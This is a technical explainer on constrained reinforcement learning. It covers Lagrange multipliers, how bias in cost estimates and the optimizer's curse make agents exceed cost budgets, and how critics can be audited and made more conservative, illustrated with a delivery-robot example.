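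The size of λ depends on the units. If the operator records the robot's time on the crowded pavement in seconds instead of minutes, a multiplier of 0.5 becomes 1/120, but the best policy stays the same. Multipliers from different tasks can therefore be compared only if the tasks measure reward and cost in the same units.

In a problem with many states, the same multiplier applies in all of them, although the remaining budget differs from state to state. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability one half, it ends up in a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between earning $10 and $20 per step, and the $20 option puts it in bad states 10% of the time. An agent that starts at this choice can take the $20, but one that starts earlier cannot,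 because its overall average would be 15%. Chong and colleagues show that the earlier-starting agent's policy is still optimal at the later state if the limit there is set to 5%, the amount left after accounting for the other branch, and that the multiplier does not change.

Haviv objected that an agent should not have to give up income because of a branch it can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues take the objection seriously because the problem comes from limiting an average over all branches, and it carries over to the multiplier.

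### Why the correct penalty does not select the right policy

Suppose the operator knows the multiplier is 0.5 at a budget of 4 and trains an ordinary agent on reward minus 0.5 times cost. Route B scores 8 − 1 = 7 and route C scores 10 − 3 = 7. Every mixture of them also scores 7, so training may return B, which leaves half the budget unspent, or C, which exceeds it by 2. Changing the penalty slightly would not fix this, because the agent would then take the same route every time.

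*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that other policies may maximise it too. It also explains why such ties should be common. Maximising the Lagrangian is an unconstrained problem, which always has a non-random solution, so if the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, at least one non-random policy must tie with them at λ*.

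In their main example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return. Tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose instead that the agent receives 1 per step at the base and a fixed bonus per step in each region. If both bonuses are below 1, it spends half of its time at the base, which leaves too little for at least one region. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, it stays in that region forever. The correct multipliers are both 1, but with these bonuses every policy earns the same, including those that never visit one of the regions, so the multipliers don't determine which policy to use.

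Complementary slackness resolves the robot's tie between B and C, because only one mixture of them costs exactly 4. In larger problems, the right mixture may be hard to find. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent operates. Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at 0.49 and changes after each trip by 0.01 times the difference between the trip's cost and the budget of 4. The robot takes C, which costs 2 more than the budget, and the multiplier rises to 0.51. It then takes B, which costs 2 less than the budget, and the multiplier falls back to 0.49. The robot alternates between the two routes and averages a cost of 4 and a reward of 9, although no single value of the multiplier produces that behaviour.

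Their theorem guarantees that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one, and that the average reward is close to optimal if the adjustments are small. It does not cover the early trips. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot takes C on about the first 25 trips and exceeds the limit by a total of about 50 minutes before it begins to alternate. It never makes up those 50 minutes, but their effect on the average becomes negligible as the number of trips grows.

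### Several budgets

With several costs, each budget has its own multiplier:

L(π, λ₁, …, λ_m) = J_r(π) − λ₁ (J_c1(π) − d₁) − … − λ_m (J_cm(π) − d_m)

The derivation of complementary slackness now shows that the products of each multiplier and its budget's slack sum to zero. None of the products can be negative, so each is zero. A positive multiplier means that its budget is fully spent, so any budget with slack has a multiplier of zero. Slater's condition has to hold jointly, meaning that a single policy must keep every cost strictly below its limit.

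Suppose the robot also uses battery charge: 1 unit on route A, 2 on B and 3 on C. If the pavement budget stays at 4 and the battery budget is 3, the best policy is the same as before. It uses 2.5 units of charge on average, so the battery budget has slack and its multiplier is zero. If the operator lowers the battery budget to 2.2, the robot can take C on only a fifth of its trips and B on the rest. The battery multiplier is now 2. The average pavement cost falls to 2.8, below the budget of 4, so the pavement multiplier drops from 0.5 to zero.

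When the battery budget is exactly 2.5, the optimal policy fully spends both budgets. The KKT conditions then hold for λ₁ = 0.5 (pavement) and λ₂ = 0 (battery), for λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 2, and for every pair on the line between them. If a solver returns the first pair, an operator might conclude that only the pavement budget limits the robot and raise it from 4 to 5. The reward would not change, because the battery budget prevents the robot from taking C more often. Raising only the battery budget does not help either, but raising the pavement budget to 5 and the battery budget to 2.75 increases the reward by 0.5. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021) note in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* that optimal multipliers need not be unique. When two or more budgets are fully spent, it is safer to re-solve the problem with the proposed budgets than to rely on the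 multipliers.

The number of policies the agent has to mix depends on how many budgets bind at the optimum. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* proves for its sensor problem that r independent binding constraints require at most r + 1 deterministic policies. When the robot has a battery budget of 3 as well as its pavement budget, only the pavement budget binds, so two routes are enough.

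### KKT conditions for neural-network policies

A network's reward and cost are generally not concave in its weights, so the KKT conditions guarantee much less. The fourth condition now requires only that the gradient of the reward equal λ times the gradient of the cost at the current weights. Weights that meet this condition are a stationary point, where no small change to them improves the Lagrangian to first order.

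A softmax policy can nearly satisfy all four conditions while performing badly. Suppose the robot's budget is 4, and its policy takes A on 99.99% of trips and splits the rest evenly between B and C. The policy is feasible and leaves almost the whole budget unspent, so we can set λ = 0. Softmax gradients are proportional to the action probabilities, and here every component of the reward gradient is below 0.001 in size. The conditions therefore nearly hold, and ordinary training would barely change the policy, even though it earns about 4 and the optimum is 9. The policy clearly violates the global version of condition 4, because at λ = 0 route C scores 10 and A scores 4.

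The sign of the multiplier also needs checking. The training method of Fan and colleagues steers the cost towards d from both sides, and they prove that if an idealised version converges, it converges to a point where the cost is exactly d and the two gradients are parallel. The ratio λ between the gradients may be negative. They guarantee λ ≥ 0 only if the point is also a local maximum among feasible policies. For example, route D, the detour, has a reward of 1 and a cost of 9, and the budget is 7. The best policy that costs exactly 7 takes C on two thirds of trips and D on one third. It earns a reward of 7, whereas C alone earns 10 and costs less. At this mixture λ is −3, because each extra unit of cost lowers the reward by 3. A negative λ at the point of convergence therefore means that the agent should spend less.

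Even the multiplier at the true constrained optimum may be useless as a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε. The solution has a valid multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), which is 0.75 for ε = 0.6. With that fixed penalty, the penalised objective is 1.25 at the solution, 1 at one end of the interval and 0.75 at the other. The solution is a stationary point of the penalised objective, but it is the maximum over the interval.

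Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is limited when the network is flexible enough. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the weights matches its action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε. The loss from solving the dual problem with the network is then at most (B₀ + ‖λ‖B) ε/(1 − γ), where B₀ and B bound the size of the per-step reward and costs, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, a multiplier of 0.5 and per-step values of at most 1, the bound is 1.5, while the total reward can reach 100.

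They tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved each penalised problem exactly, the duality gap was effectively zero. When they forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task. They concede that most networks used in practice don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a fixed type of distribution. Such a network may be unable to represent a mixture of two very different actions, which a constrained optimum often requires.

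## Predicting the true violation from an error in the cost estimate

If training stops with the estimated cost exactly at the budget, the true cost misses the budget by exactly the error in the estimate. Let b(π) be the amount by which the learner underestimates the cost of policy π:

b(π) = J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π)

A negative b(π) means that the learner overestimates the cost. When the estimated cost equals d, the true cost is:

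J_c(π) = d + b(π)

An underestimate of half a minute per trip therefore causes a violation of the same size. If the estimated cost is below d, the estimated slack is ŝ = d − Ĵ_c(π) and the true cost is d − ŝ + b(π), so the policy exceeds the limit only if b(π) is larger than ŝ.

The estimated cost often ends at exactly d, because a learner that plans with the wrong step costs or transition probabilities is still solving a CMDP, and the mixing proof applies to that CMDP as well as to the true one. The same test, applied to the learner's estimates, shows whether the estimated cost will end at exactly d.

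A cost critic's errors can be more irregular, and its estimates need not be linear in the occupancy measure. The proof then no longer applies, but some algorithms, such as Fan and colleagues', still push the estimate towards d. Their convergence proof assumes that the learner knows the true gap between cost and budget. If the gap is estimated instead, the algorithm steers the true cost towards d + b(π).

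Errors in the reward estimate are less dangerous than errors in the cost estimate. If the cost estimates are exact, every policy that looks feasible is feasible, so a wrong reward estimate can only lead to a worse choice among feasible policies. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 4 and the learner estimates route B's reward as 5 instead of 8. Mixing A and C then looks better than using B, so the robot takes C on two thirds of its trips and A on the rest. It earns 8 instead of the optimal 9, but its cost is still 4.

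### Underestimating every route, or only one

Suppose the learner underestimates the cost of every route by 0.5, perhaps because it corrects for a sensor delay that does not exist. Routes B and C then appear to cost 1.5 and 5.5. With a budget of 4, the robot takes C on (4 − 1.5)/(5.5 − 1.5) = 62.5% of trips and B on the rest. The true cost is 4.5 and the reward is 9.25.

A constant bias has the same effect as raising the budget by that amount. The extra reward of 0.25 is the multiplier of 0.5 times the bias of 0.5. This calculation is exact only while the frontier stays straight. If the bias is 3, C appears to cost 3 and the robot takes it on every trip. The true cost is then 6, which exceeds the budget by 2. The violation is 1 less than the bias because the robot has an estimated slack of 1 that it cannot use.

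Suppose the learner underestimates only route C's cost, as 5 instead of 6. The robot takes C on (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3 of trips, so the true cost is 4.67 and the reward is 9.33. The error on C is 1 but applies to only two thirds of trips, so b(π) is 0.67.

An operator who measured the error on the correct policy, the even mixture of B and C, would have found an underestimate of only 0.5. The actual violation is larger because the error also changes the policy, shifting trips towards the route that looks too cheap. If the learner underestimates C by e, for e up to 2, the true cost is:

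J_c = 2 + 8/(4 − e)

Errors of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 lead to violations of 0.29, 0.67, 1.2 and 2, so doubling the error from 1 to 2 triples the violation.

In each of these cases, the underestimate also raises the reward. Fan and colleagues derive, to first order, how much reward a neural-network policy gains per unit of extra cost when it moves along the cost gradient. This ratio is the inner product of the reward and cost gradients divided by the squared length of the cost gradient, and it equals λ at a point that satisfies the KKT conditions. A small underestimate b therefore adds about λb to the reward. An operator who sees only the reward and the estimated cost would mistake this gain for better training.

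### Noise that averages to zero

An estimate can be right on average and still cause violations. Suppose the learner estimates C's cost as 5 or 7 with equal probability. If the estimate is 5, the robot takes C on two thirds of trips and the true cost is 4.67. If it is 7, the robot takes C on 40% of trips and the true cost is 3.6. Half of the training runs exceed the budget, and so does the average true cost of 4.13.

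The robot uses C more often when C's cost is underestimated, so the two errors do not cancel. The underestimate has a weight of two thirds and the overestimate a weight of 0.4.

Choosing between finished runs makes a violation more likely. Both robots have an estimated cost of exactly 4, but the first has a reward of 9.33 and the second 8.8, so an operator who chooses the higher reward deploys the robot that violates the limit. With n independent runs, the chosen robot is safe only if all n learners overestimated C. The probability of a violation is therefore 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 97% with five runs.

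Noise that averages zero does not always raise the average cost. At a budget of 5.9, a learner that estimates route C's cost as 5 takes C on every trip, for a true cost of 6. A learner that estimates it as 7 takes C on 78% of trips, for a true cost of 5.12. Half of the runs exceed the budget, but the average true cost is 5.56, well below it, because C costs 6 and no run can go over by more than 0.1.

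More data makes the violations smaller but not less frequent. For small errors at a budget of 4, the formula above is approximately:

J_c ≈ 4 + e/2 + e²/8

If one measured trip on C has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 trips has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical run then ends up about 0.05 above or below the budget, and the average over many runs exceeds it by about 0.001. But if positive and negative errors are equally likely, half of the runs still exceed the budget, however many trips the learner measures.

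### Why sampled constraints fail about half the time

In operations research, this problem arises in sample average approximation, which replaces an expected value with the mean of a random sample and solves the resulting optimization problem. Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello (2016), in *Scenario Generation and Sampling*, give a minimal example of finding the smallest x that is at least the mean of a normal random variable whose true mean is 0. The correct answer is 0, but the sampled answer is the sample mean, which is below 0 half the time. A larger sample moves the answer closer to 0 without changing that probability.

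*Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) explains that, in general, if the true optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible set, the sampled optimum will probably lie on the boundary of the sampled set, where a small error can make it violate the true limit. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) shows that with a single expected-value constraint, the sampled solution violates the true limit about half the time. This result requires a unique optimum and strict complementarity. Strict complementarity excludes problems where the constraint doesn't affect the solution, and in a CMDP it corresponds to a positive multiplier.

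Convergence results are consistent with this, since sampled solutions can converge to the right answer and still exceed the limit half the time. *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs* (Wang and Ahmed, 2007) analyses how fast such solutions converge and adds a statistical procedure for validating them.

If the budget equals the lowest achievable cost, the sampled problem may have no solution. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2022), in *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Programming with Equality Constraints*, consider the requirement that u² plus the mean of a symmetric random variable equal zero. The true mean is 0, so u = 0 works. But at every sample size, the sample mean is positive half the time, and then no u works. The same happens if the requirement is "at most zero", since u² cannot be negative. For the robot, the corresponding budget is 0,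 and any positive error in the estimated cost of route A makes every policy look infeasible.

### Choosing among many noisy estimates

The robot's errors become much more serious when it can choose among several routes with independent errors. Suppose there are ten copies of route C, each with a true cost of 6 and a reward of 10. The learner's cost estimate for each copy has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a budget of 4, the robot uses only one of the copies, the one with the lowest estimated cost.

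On average, the lowest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 too low. With that error, the route appears to cost 4.46, the robot takes it on 81% of trips, and the true average cost per trip is about 5.25. Averaging over all possible errors gives nearly the same figure. In about a fifth of runs, the lowest estimate is below 4, and the robot takes that copy on every trip at a true cost of 6.

| Copies of C | Average underestimate of the cheapest-looking copy | True cost at that error | Chance of a violation |
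|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.33 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.54 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.82 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.25 | 99.9% |

The robot stays within its budget only if the learner overestimates the cost of every copy. With ten copies, this happens once in 1,024 runs on average. The bias comes entirely from choosing the lowest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own.

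Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. They showed that the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. The averages in the table are theirs, with the sign reversed because the robot picks the lowest cost instead of the highest value.

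Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof, which also works for costs. Let i be the option with the lowest estimate and j the option with the lowest true cost. Write c for true costs and ĉ for estimates:

c_i − ĉ_i ≥ c_j − ĉ_i ≥ c_j − ĉ_j

The first step holds because j has the lowest true cost, and the second because i has the lowest estimated cost. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the average underestimate of the chosen option's cost is at least zero.

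Ten identical routes are close to a worst case. If the options differ in cost, the learner is more likely to pick the right one, and an unbiased estimate of the right option causes no disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a simulation error made the effect appear to shrink faster than it does as Δ grows. Their 2007 correction raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations at Δ = 1, and from 0.05 to 0.21 at Δ = 2. Differences about as large as the noise remove only about a third of the effect.

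Correlated errors also weaken this effect. If all ten copies of C share one faulty sensor and the same error, choosing the copy with the lowest estimate no longer favors an underestimate, and the chance of a violation returns to 50%. A shared error can still be biased, in which case it raises the true cost just as a bias on a single route does.

A CMDP offers far more than ten options. With 20 states and 4 actions in each, there are about a trillion deterministic policies. For n normal errors with equal spread, the largest averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, whether or not the errors are independent. This bound is about 7.4 for a trillion policies. The true figure is usually much smaller, because policies that visit the same states share most of their errors. Selection can therefore multiply the effect of noise several times, but by much less than the number of policies might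 suggest.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, a 2026 paper on optimization with learned constraints, measures the probability that the decision an optimizer returns violates the true constraint. It focuses on the returned decision because the optimizer picks the point with the lowest objective value that satisfies the learned constraint, which is not a random draw from the data. Similarly, a cost critic's average error over a test set can be close to zero while b(π) is large for the policy that training selects.

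Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which would remove the average violation. If Ĵ_c(π) is the correct average of J_c(π) given the data, the true cost of whatever policy the learner selects also averages Ĵ_c(π), because the data alone determine the selection. When the estimated cost is d, the true cost therefore averages d, though it is above d in some runs and below d in others. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. In the ten-route example, a good prior would already have to reflect that the copies cost about the same.

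### When slack prevents a violation

With a budget of 7, no underestimate of cost can make the robot exceed the budget, because route C has the highest reward and its true cost is 6. If the learner estimates that C costs 5, or even 1, the robot takes C on every trip, and the true cost is still 6. Overestimates do not cause a violation either. If the learner estimates that C costs 8, the robot takes it on five sixths of trips, and its average reward drops from 10 to 9.67.

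This protection depends on C being the only policy with the highest reward. If another route also had a reward of 10 but a true cost of 9, the learner could underestimate that cost as 6.5 and choose that route. The reward estimates also have to be right, because errors in them are harmless only if the cost estimates are correct. If the learner thinks route D, the detour through the market, has a reward of 11 and a cost of 7, the robot takes D and exceeds the budget by 2.

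Slack in the estimated problem is much weaker evidence. Suppose the budget is 5 and the learner estimates C's cost as 4.5. C then looks feasible and has the highest reward, so the robot always takes it. The computed slack is 0.5 and the computed multiplier is zero, so complementary slackness holds in the estimated problem and the budget appears to make no difference. C's true cost is 6, however, so the policy violates the budget by 1, and the true multiplier is 0.5. The identity gives the same violation, since b(π) is 1.5 and exceeds the estimated slack of 0.5 by 1.

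Restricting the robot to a single route can also protect it from violating the limit. At a budget of 4, its best single route is B, which leaves a slack of 2. The robot then violates the limit only if the learner underestimates C's cost by at least 2. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, this happens 2.3% of the time. Averaging four measurements halves the standard deviation and reduces the chance to about 0.003%. A robot that may mix routes earns more, but it violates the limit half the time, however many measurements are averaged.

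*On Feasibility of Sample Average Approximation Solutions* (Liu, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for convex problems in which a decision is infeasible if it can fail in some scenarios, such as a reservoir that is too small for a drought. If all the true optimal solutions lie in the interior of the feasible set, the share of sampled solutions that are infeasible falls exponentially with the sample size. This is because only errors above a fixed minimum size can move an interior solution across the limit, and such errors are very rare in large samples. At the boundary, any error in the wrong direction is enough.

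### The worst-case bound for Constrained Policy Optimization

Even with exact measurements of the current policy, the learner's prediction of a new policy's cost has some error. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) bounds this error for an algorithm usually called CPO. At each update, CPO looks for a better policy close to the current one and requires the new policy's predicted cost to be at most d. It predicts this cost by combining the new policy's action probabilities with the states that the current policy visits, because the new policy has not run yet and the states it would visit are unknown.

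Suppose an agent enters a yard with probability 0.1 and, once there, drives fast with probability 0.1. Driving fast has a cost of 1, so the current expected cost is 0.01. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, which makes the true expected cost 0.04. CPO's formula adds 0.01 for entering the yard more often and 0.01 for driving fast more often at the old rate of visits, so it predicts 0.03. It omits the extra fast driving on the extra visits. If the budget is 0.03, the formula predicts that the update will meet it exactly, but the true cost exceeds it by 0.01.

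The smaller the change in the policy, the smaller this error. CPO therefore limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, to at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies:

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. An action's cost advantage is how much more cost it leads to than the current policy's usual behaviour in that state. If the policy does not change, ε is zero.

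The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows a violation of 140. If the cost at each step is at most 1, the total cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. To guarantee a violation of at most 1 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.0000005. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a strict theoretical guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. Benchmarks are therefore needed to measure how far CPO agents actually exceed the cost limit.

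The bound also assumes that the learner knows the current policy's cost and cost advantages exactly. In practice it estimates both, often with a cost critic, and the estimation errors add to b(π). Even if δ were small enough to remove the prediction error, a critic that underestimates the current cost by 5 would still let the agent overspend by 5.

### Allowing a small violation or none

Learning a policy that may slightly exceed its budget can require much less data than learning one that must stay within it. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) compare these two goals in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy must come within ε of the best feasible reward and may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it must meet the same reward requirement without exceeding the budget. Both guarantees must hold with high probability.

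They assume that the learner can query a simulator for a random next state from any state-action pair. For S states and A actions, with constants and logarithmic factors left out, the number of samples needed is:

- relaxed feasibility: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)
- strict feasibility: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the largest slack that any policy has. The first figure is the same as for an unconstrained problem. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for strict feasibility, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

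Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the ratio is (100/ζ)². If some policy has zero cost, ζ equals the budget. Strict feasibility then requires 16 times as much data as relaxed feasibility when the budget is 25, and 400 times as much when it is 5.

The mixing argument explains where this ratio comes from. To rule out violations, the learner has to plan for a budget of at most d − Δ, where Δ is the largest possible error in its cost estimate. It can lower its cost by Δ by following the lowest-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ. Total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this loses at most Δ/((1 − γ)ζ) in reward. To keep the loss within ε, the error must be at most (1 − γ)ζε. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error, so this takes 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples as an error of ε would.

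Selection also complicates the proof, because the learner chooses its policy with the same data it uses to estimate costs. An error bound for a policy fixed in advance would not apply to the policy it returns. Vaswani and colleagues restrict the multiplier to a finite grid and slightly perturb the rewards at random, which lets them bound the error for every multiplier the algorithm might use. Their algorithm requires ζ as an input, but they show that a learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 with additional samples.

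Most robots cannot jump to an arbitrary state to collect a sample. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, remove that assumption and let the agent learn from ordinary episodes of H steps. Their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. Strict feasibility therefore takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes, the same factor as before with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). To encourage exploration, the algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so the underestimate b(π) is positive at first and shrinks as the agent gathers data.

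The gap also appears when the limit applies to a long-run average. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find that strict feasibility multiplies the required data by 1/ζ², and prove a matching lower bound. Here ζ measures slack per step, so it is at most 1. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers problems with several budgets. Its Slater constant is the largest minimum slack across the budgets that any policy can achieve. One very tight budget can therefore greatly increase the data needed for strict feasibility, even if all the others are loose.

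## Finding out where the cost estimate is wrong

If a policy's estimated cost equals the budget, its true cost exceeds the budget by b(π), the amount of the underestimate. To fix this, an auditor has to measure b(π) and find its cause. The learner may record the cost of each step correctly but predict the total badly. Or the recorded costs may be wrong, because a sensor misses events or a model that supplies the costs makes mistakes.

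Three measurements tell these faults apart. For the delivery robot with a budget of 4, they might look like this:

| Measurement | Cost per trip |
|---|---|
| The cost critic's prediction | 4.0 |
| Average recorded cost over fresh trips | 4.6 |
| Average cost on the same trips, timed by people with stopwatches | 5.3 |

The violation is 1.3, of which the critic accounts for 0.6 and the sensor for 0.7. If J_rec(π) is the expected total of the recorded costs, then:

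b(π) = (J_c(π) − J_rec(π)) + (J_rec(π) − Ĵ_c(π))

Running the fresh trips first is sensible because they need no outside information, whereas timing with stopwatches requires people. But if the fresh trips show that the critic is wrong, an auditor should still do the stopwatch check. Suppose the critic overestimates the recorded cost by 0.7 and the sensor misses 0.7. The two errors cancel and the robot stays within its budget, but if somebody then repairs only the critic, the true cost rises to 4.7.

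### Why cost critics tend to underestimate

Most cost critics learn by bootstrapping. The critic moves its prediction for one step towards the cost observed at that step plus its own discounted prediction for the next step. This saves data, because the critic can update before an episode ends, but it also passes an error in one state's prediction back to every state that leads there.

Training also favours errors in one direction. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the multiplier is positive, each policy update favours actions with a low predicted cost. Some of these actions really are cheap, and others only look cheap because the critic underestimates them. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected future cost of taking action a in state s, and let ε(a) be an error that averages zero for each action. Then:

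E[ minₐ (Q_c(s, a) + ε(a)) ] ≤ minₐ Q_c(s, a)

This is the optimizer's curse again, except that it now operates in every state during training and bootstrapping adds up the results.

For example, a robot passes a long row of junctions and can turn left or right at each one. Both turns have the same true future cost, and the critic's prediction for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lower of the two predictions is on average 0.056 too low. The critic uses that lower prediction to train its estimate for the previous junction, where taking the lower of two noisy predictions again adds another 0.056 to the underestimate. Over 20 junctions, the underestimate grows to 1.13 without discounting. In an endless row with γ = 0.99, it approaches 5.6, so a robot whose estimated cost exactly meets a budget of 25 has a true cost of about 30.6.

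The example is harsher than most real tasks because the actions tie exactly, the errors are independent and the robot chooses actions by cost alone. However, the errors are small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Wu and colleagues expect larger errors in off-policy methods, which learn from data collected by older policies, because the critic must predict the cost of behaviour that is rare in that data.

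If the multiplier is zero, the policy does not favor actions because their estimated cost is low, and this source of bias disappears. The bias is therefore worst in problems where the best policy uses the whole cost budget.

### Why cost errors matter more than reward errors

A reward critic that adds 3 to the value of every route does not change what the robot does, because the routes stay in the same order. A cost critic that subtracts 0.5 from the predicted cost of every route also preserves their order, but the robot exceeds the budget by 0.5 because the learner compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues draw this contrast, as do Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*.

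In a constrained problem, the size of the reward differences matters as well as the ranking, because the robot weighs those differences against cost. Both papers are therefore a little too generous in suggesting that reward estimates remain useful as long as they rank the actions correctly. The learner that underestimated route B's reward still ranked the three routes correctly, but the robot abandoned B and earned less. It stayed within its budget, so the contrast between reward and cost errors still holds for safety.

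An error near the limit can also push the multiplier the wrong way. If the limit is 4, the true cost is 4.2 and the estimate is 3.9, the multiplier falls when it should rise. The policy then takes more risk, and the multiplier stops falling only when the estimate reaches 4. If the estimate is still 0.3 too low at that point, the true cost is 4.3.

### Comparing the critic with fresh episodes

To measure the critic's error, the auditor freezes the policy, runs new episodes, and adds up each episode's recorded costs, using the critic's discount factor. The average of these totals estimates J_rec(π). The auditor then compares this average with the critic's average prediction for the starting states of those episodes.

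The average cost of fresh episodes has no minimisation bias, because it doesn't come from picking the lowest of several predictions, but it does have sampling error. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the average is 2 with 100 episodes and about 0.6 with 1,000.

Wu and colleagues made this comparison while training SAC-Lag, an off-policy algorithm that adds a Lagrange multiplier to the standard soft actor-critic method. At each point, they tested the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted cost. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at meeting the cost limit.

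*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested CPO and PID Lagrangian, which sets the multiplier with a feedback controller, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. The critics underestimated the cost consistently and significantly in several environments. Both methods normally learn from data that the current policy has just collected, so old data cannot be the whole explanation. The error changes during training, and both papers show its size only as curves, so an operator has to measure it on their own task.

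Whether a biased critic causes a lasting violation depends on which number the algorithm compares with the budget. In the off-policy methods of Wu and colleagues, the multiplier follows the critic's prediction, so the critic's error carries over into the final cost. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that the multiplier in PID Lagrangian instead depends on the cost of actual episodes. A biased critic can still steer individual policy updates towards unsafe actions, which is how Gao and colleagues explain the violations they see during training. But the multiplier keeps responding to the recorded cost, so an underestimate by the critic is a less convincing explanation for a violation that persists.

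Comparing a critic's discounted cost estimate with an undiscounted episode total can make a correct estimate look wrong. A common Safety Gym budget is a total undiscounted cost of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the cost accrues evenly, a perfect critic with γ = 0.99 predicts about 2.5 for a policy that exactly meets this limit. Subtracting 2.5 from 25 would wrongly suggest that the critic underestimates the cost by 22.5.

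The other mistake is to use the same test episodes to choose a policy and to estimate its cost. If the auditor tests twenty saved versions of a policy and keeps the one with the lowest average cost, that average is probably too low, for the same reason that the lowest cost estimate among ten routes is. The auditor needs to test the chosen version again on new episodes.

### Making the critic more cautious

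Wu and colleagues replace the single cost critic with several. The networks have the same structure and train on the same data but start from different random weights. The learner then uses an upper-confidence estimate:

Q_UCB(s, a) = (mean of the networks' predictions) + k × (their standard deviation)

The predicted cost is higher where the networks disagree, which pushes the policy away from those areas. The full algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), combines this estimate with a quadratic penalty that damps oscillations. CAL uses four networks on simulated running tasks and six on Safety Gym, and k is 0.5 on all but one task.

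A larger k generally lowered the policy's cost, both in training and in separate tests, but too large a value also limited the reward. With k = 0, the learner uses the plain average of the critics, with no safety margin. Violations then became much more frequent, and on two Safety Gym tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the policy never settled within its cost limit. Averaging several critics was therefore not enough to control the cost without the safety margin.

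As training with CAL went on, the networks' estimates came to agree and the upper estimate approached the measured cost. This is desirable because a permanent overestimate would leave part of the budget unused. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because networks trained on the same data can have the same errors. Early in training on PointButton2, even the upper estimate did not exceed the measured cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn.

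Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simpler remedy, which trains two cost critics and uses the higher prediction. The remedy reduced the underestimate but did not remove it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the two networks.

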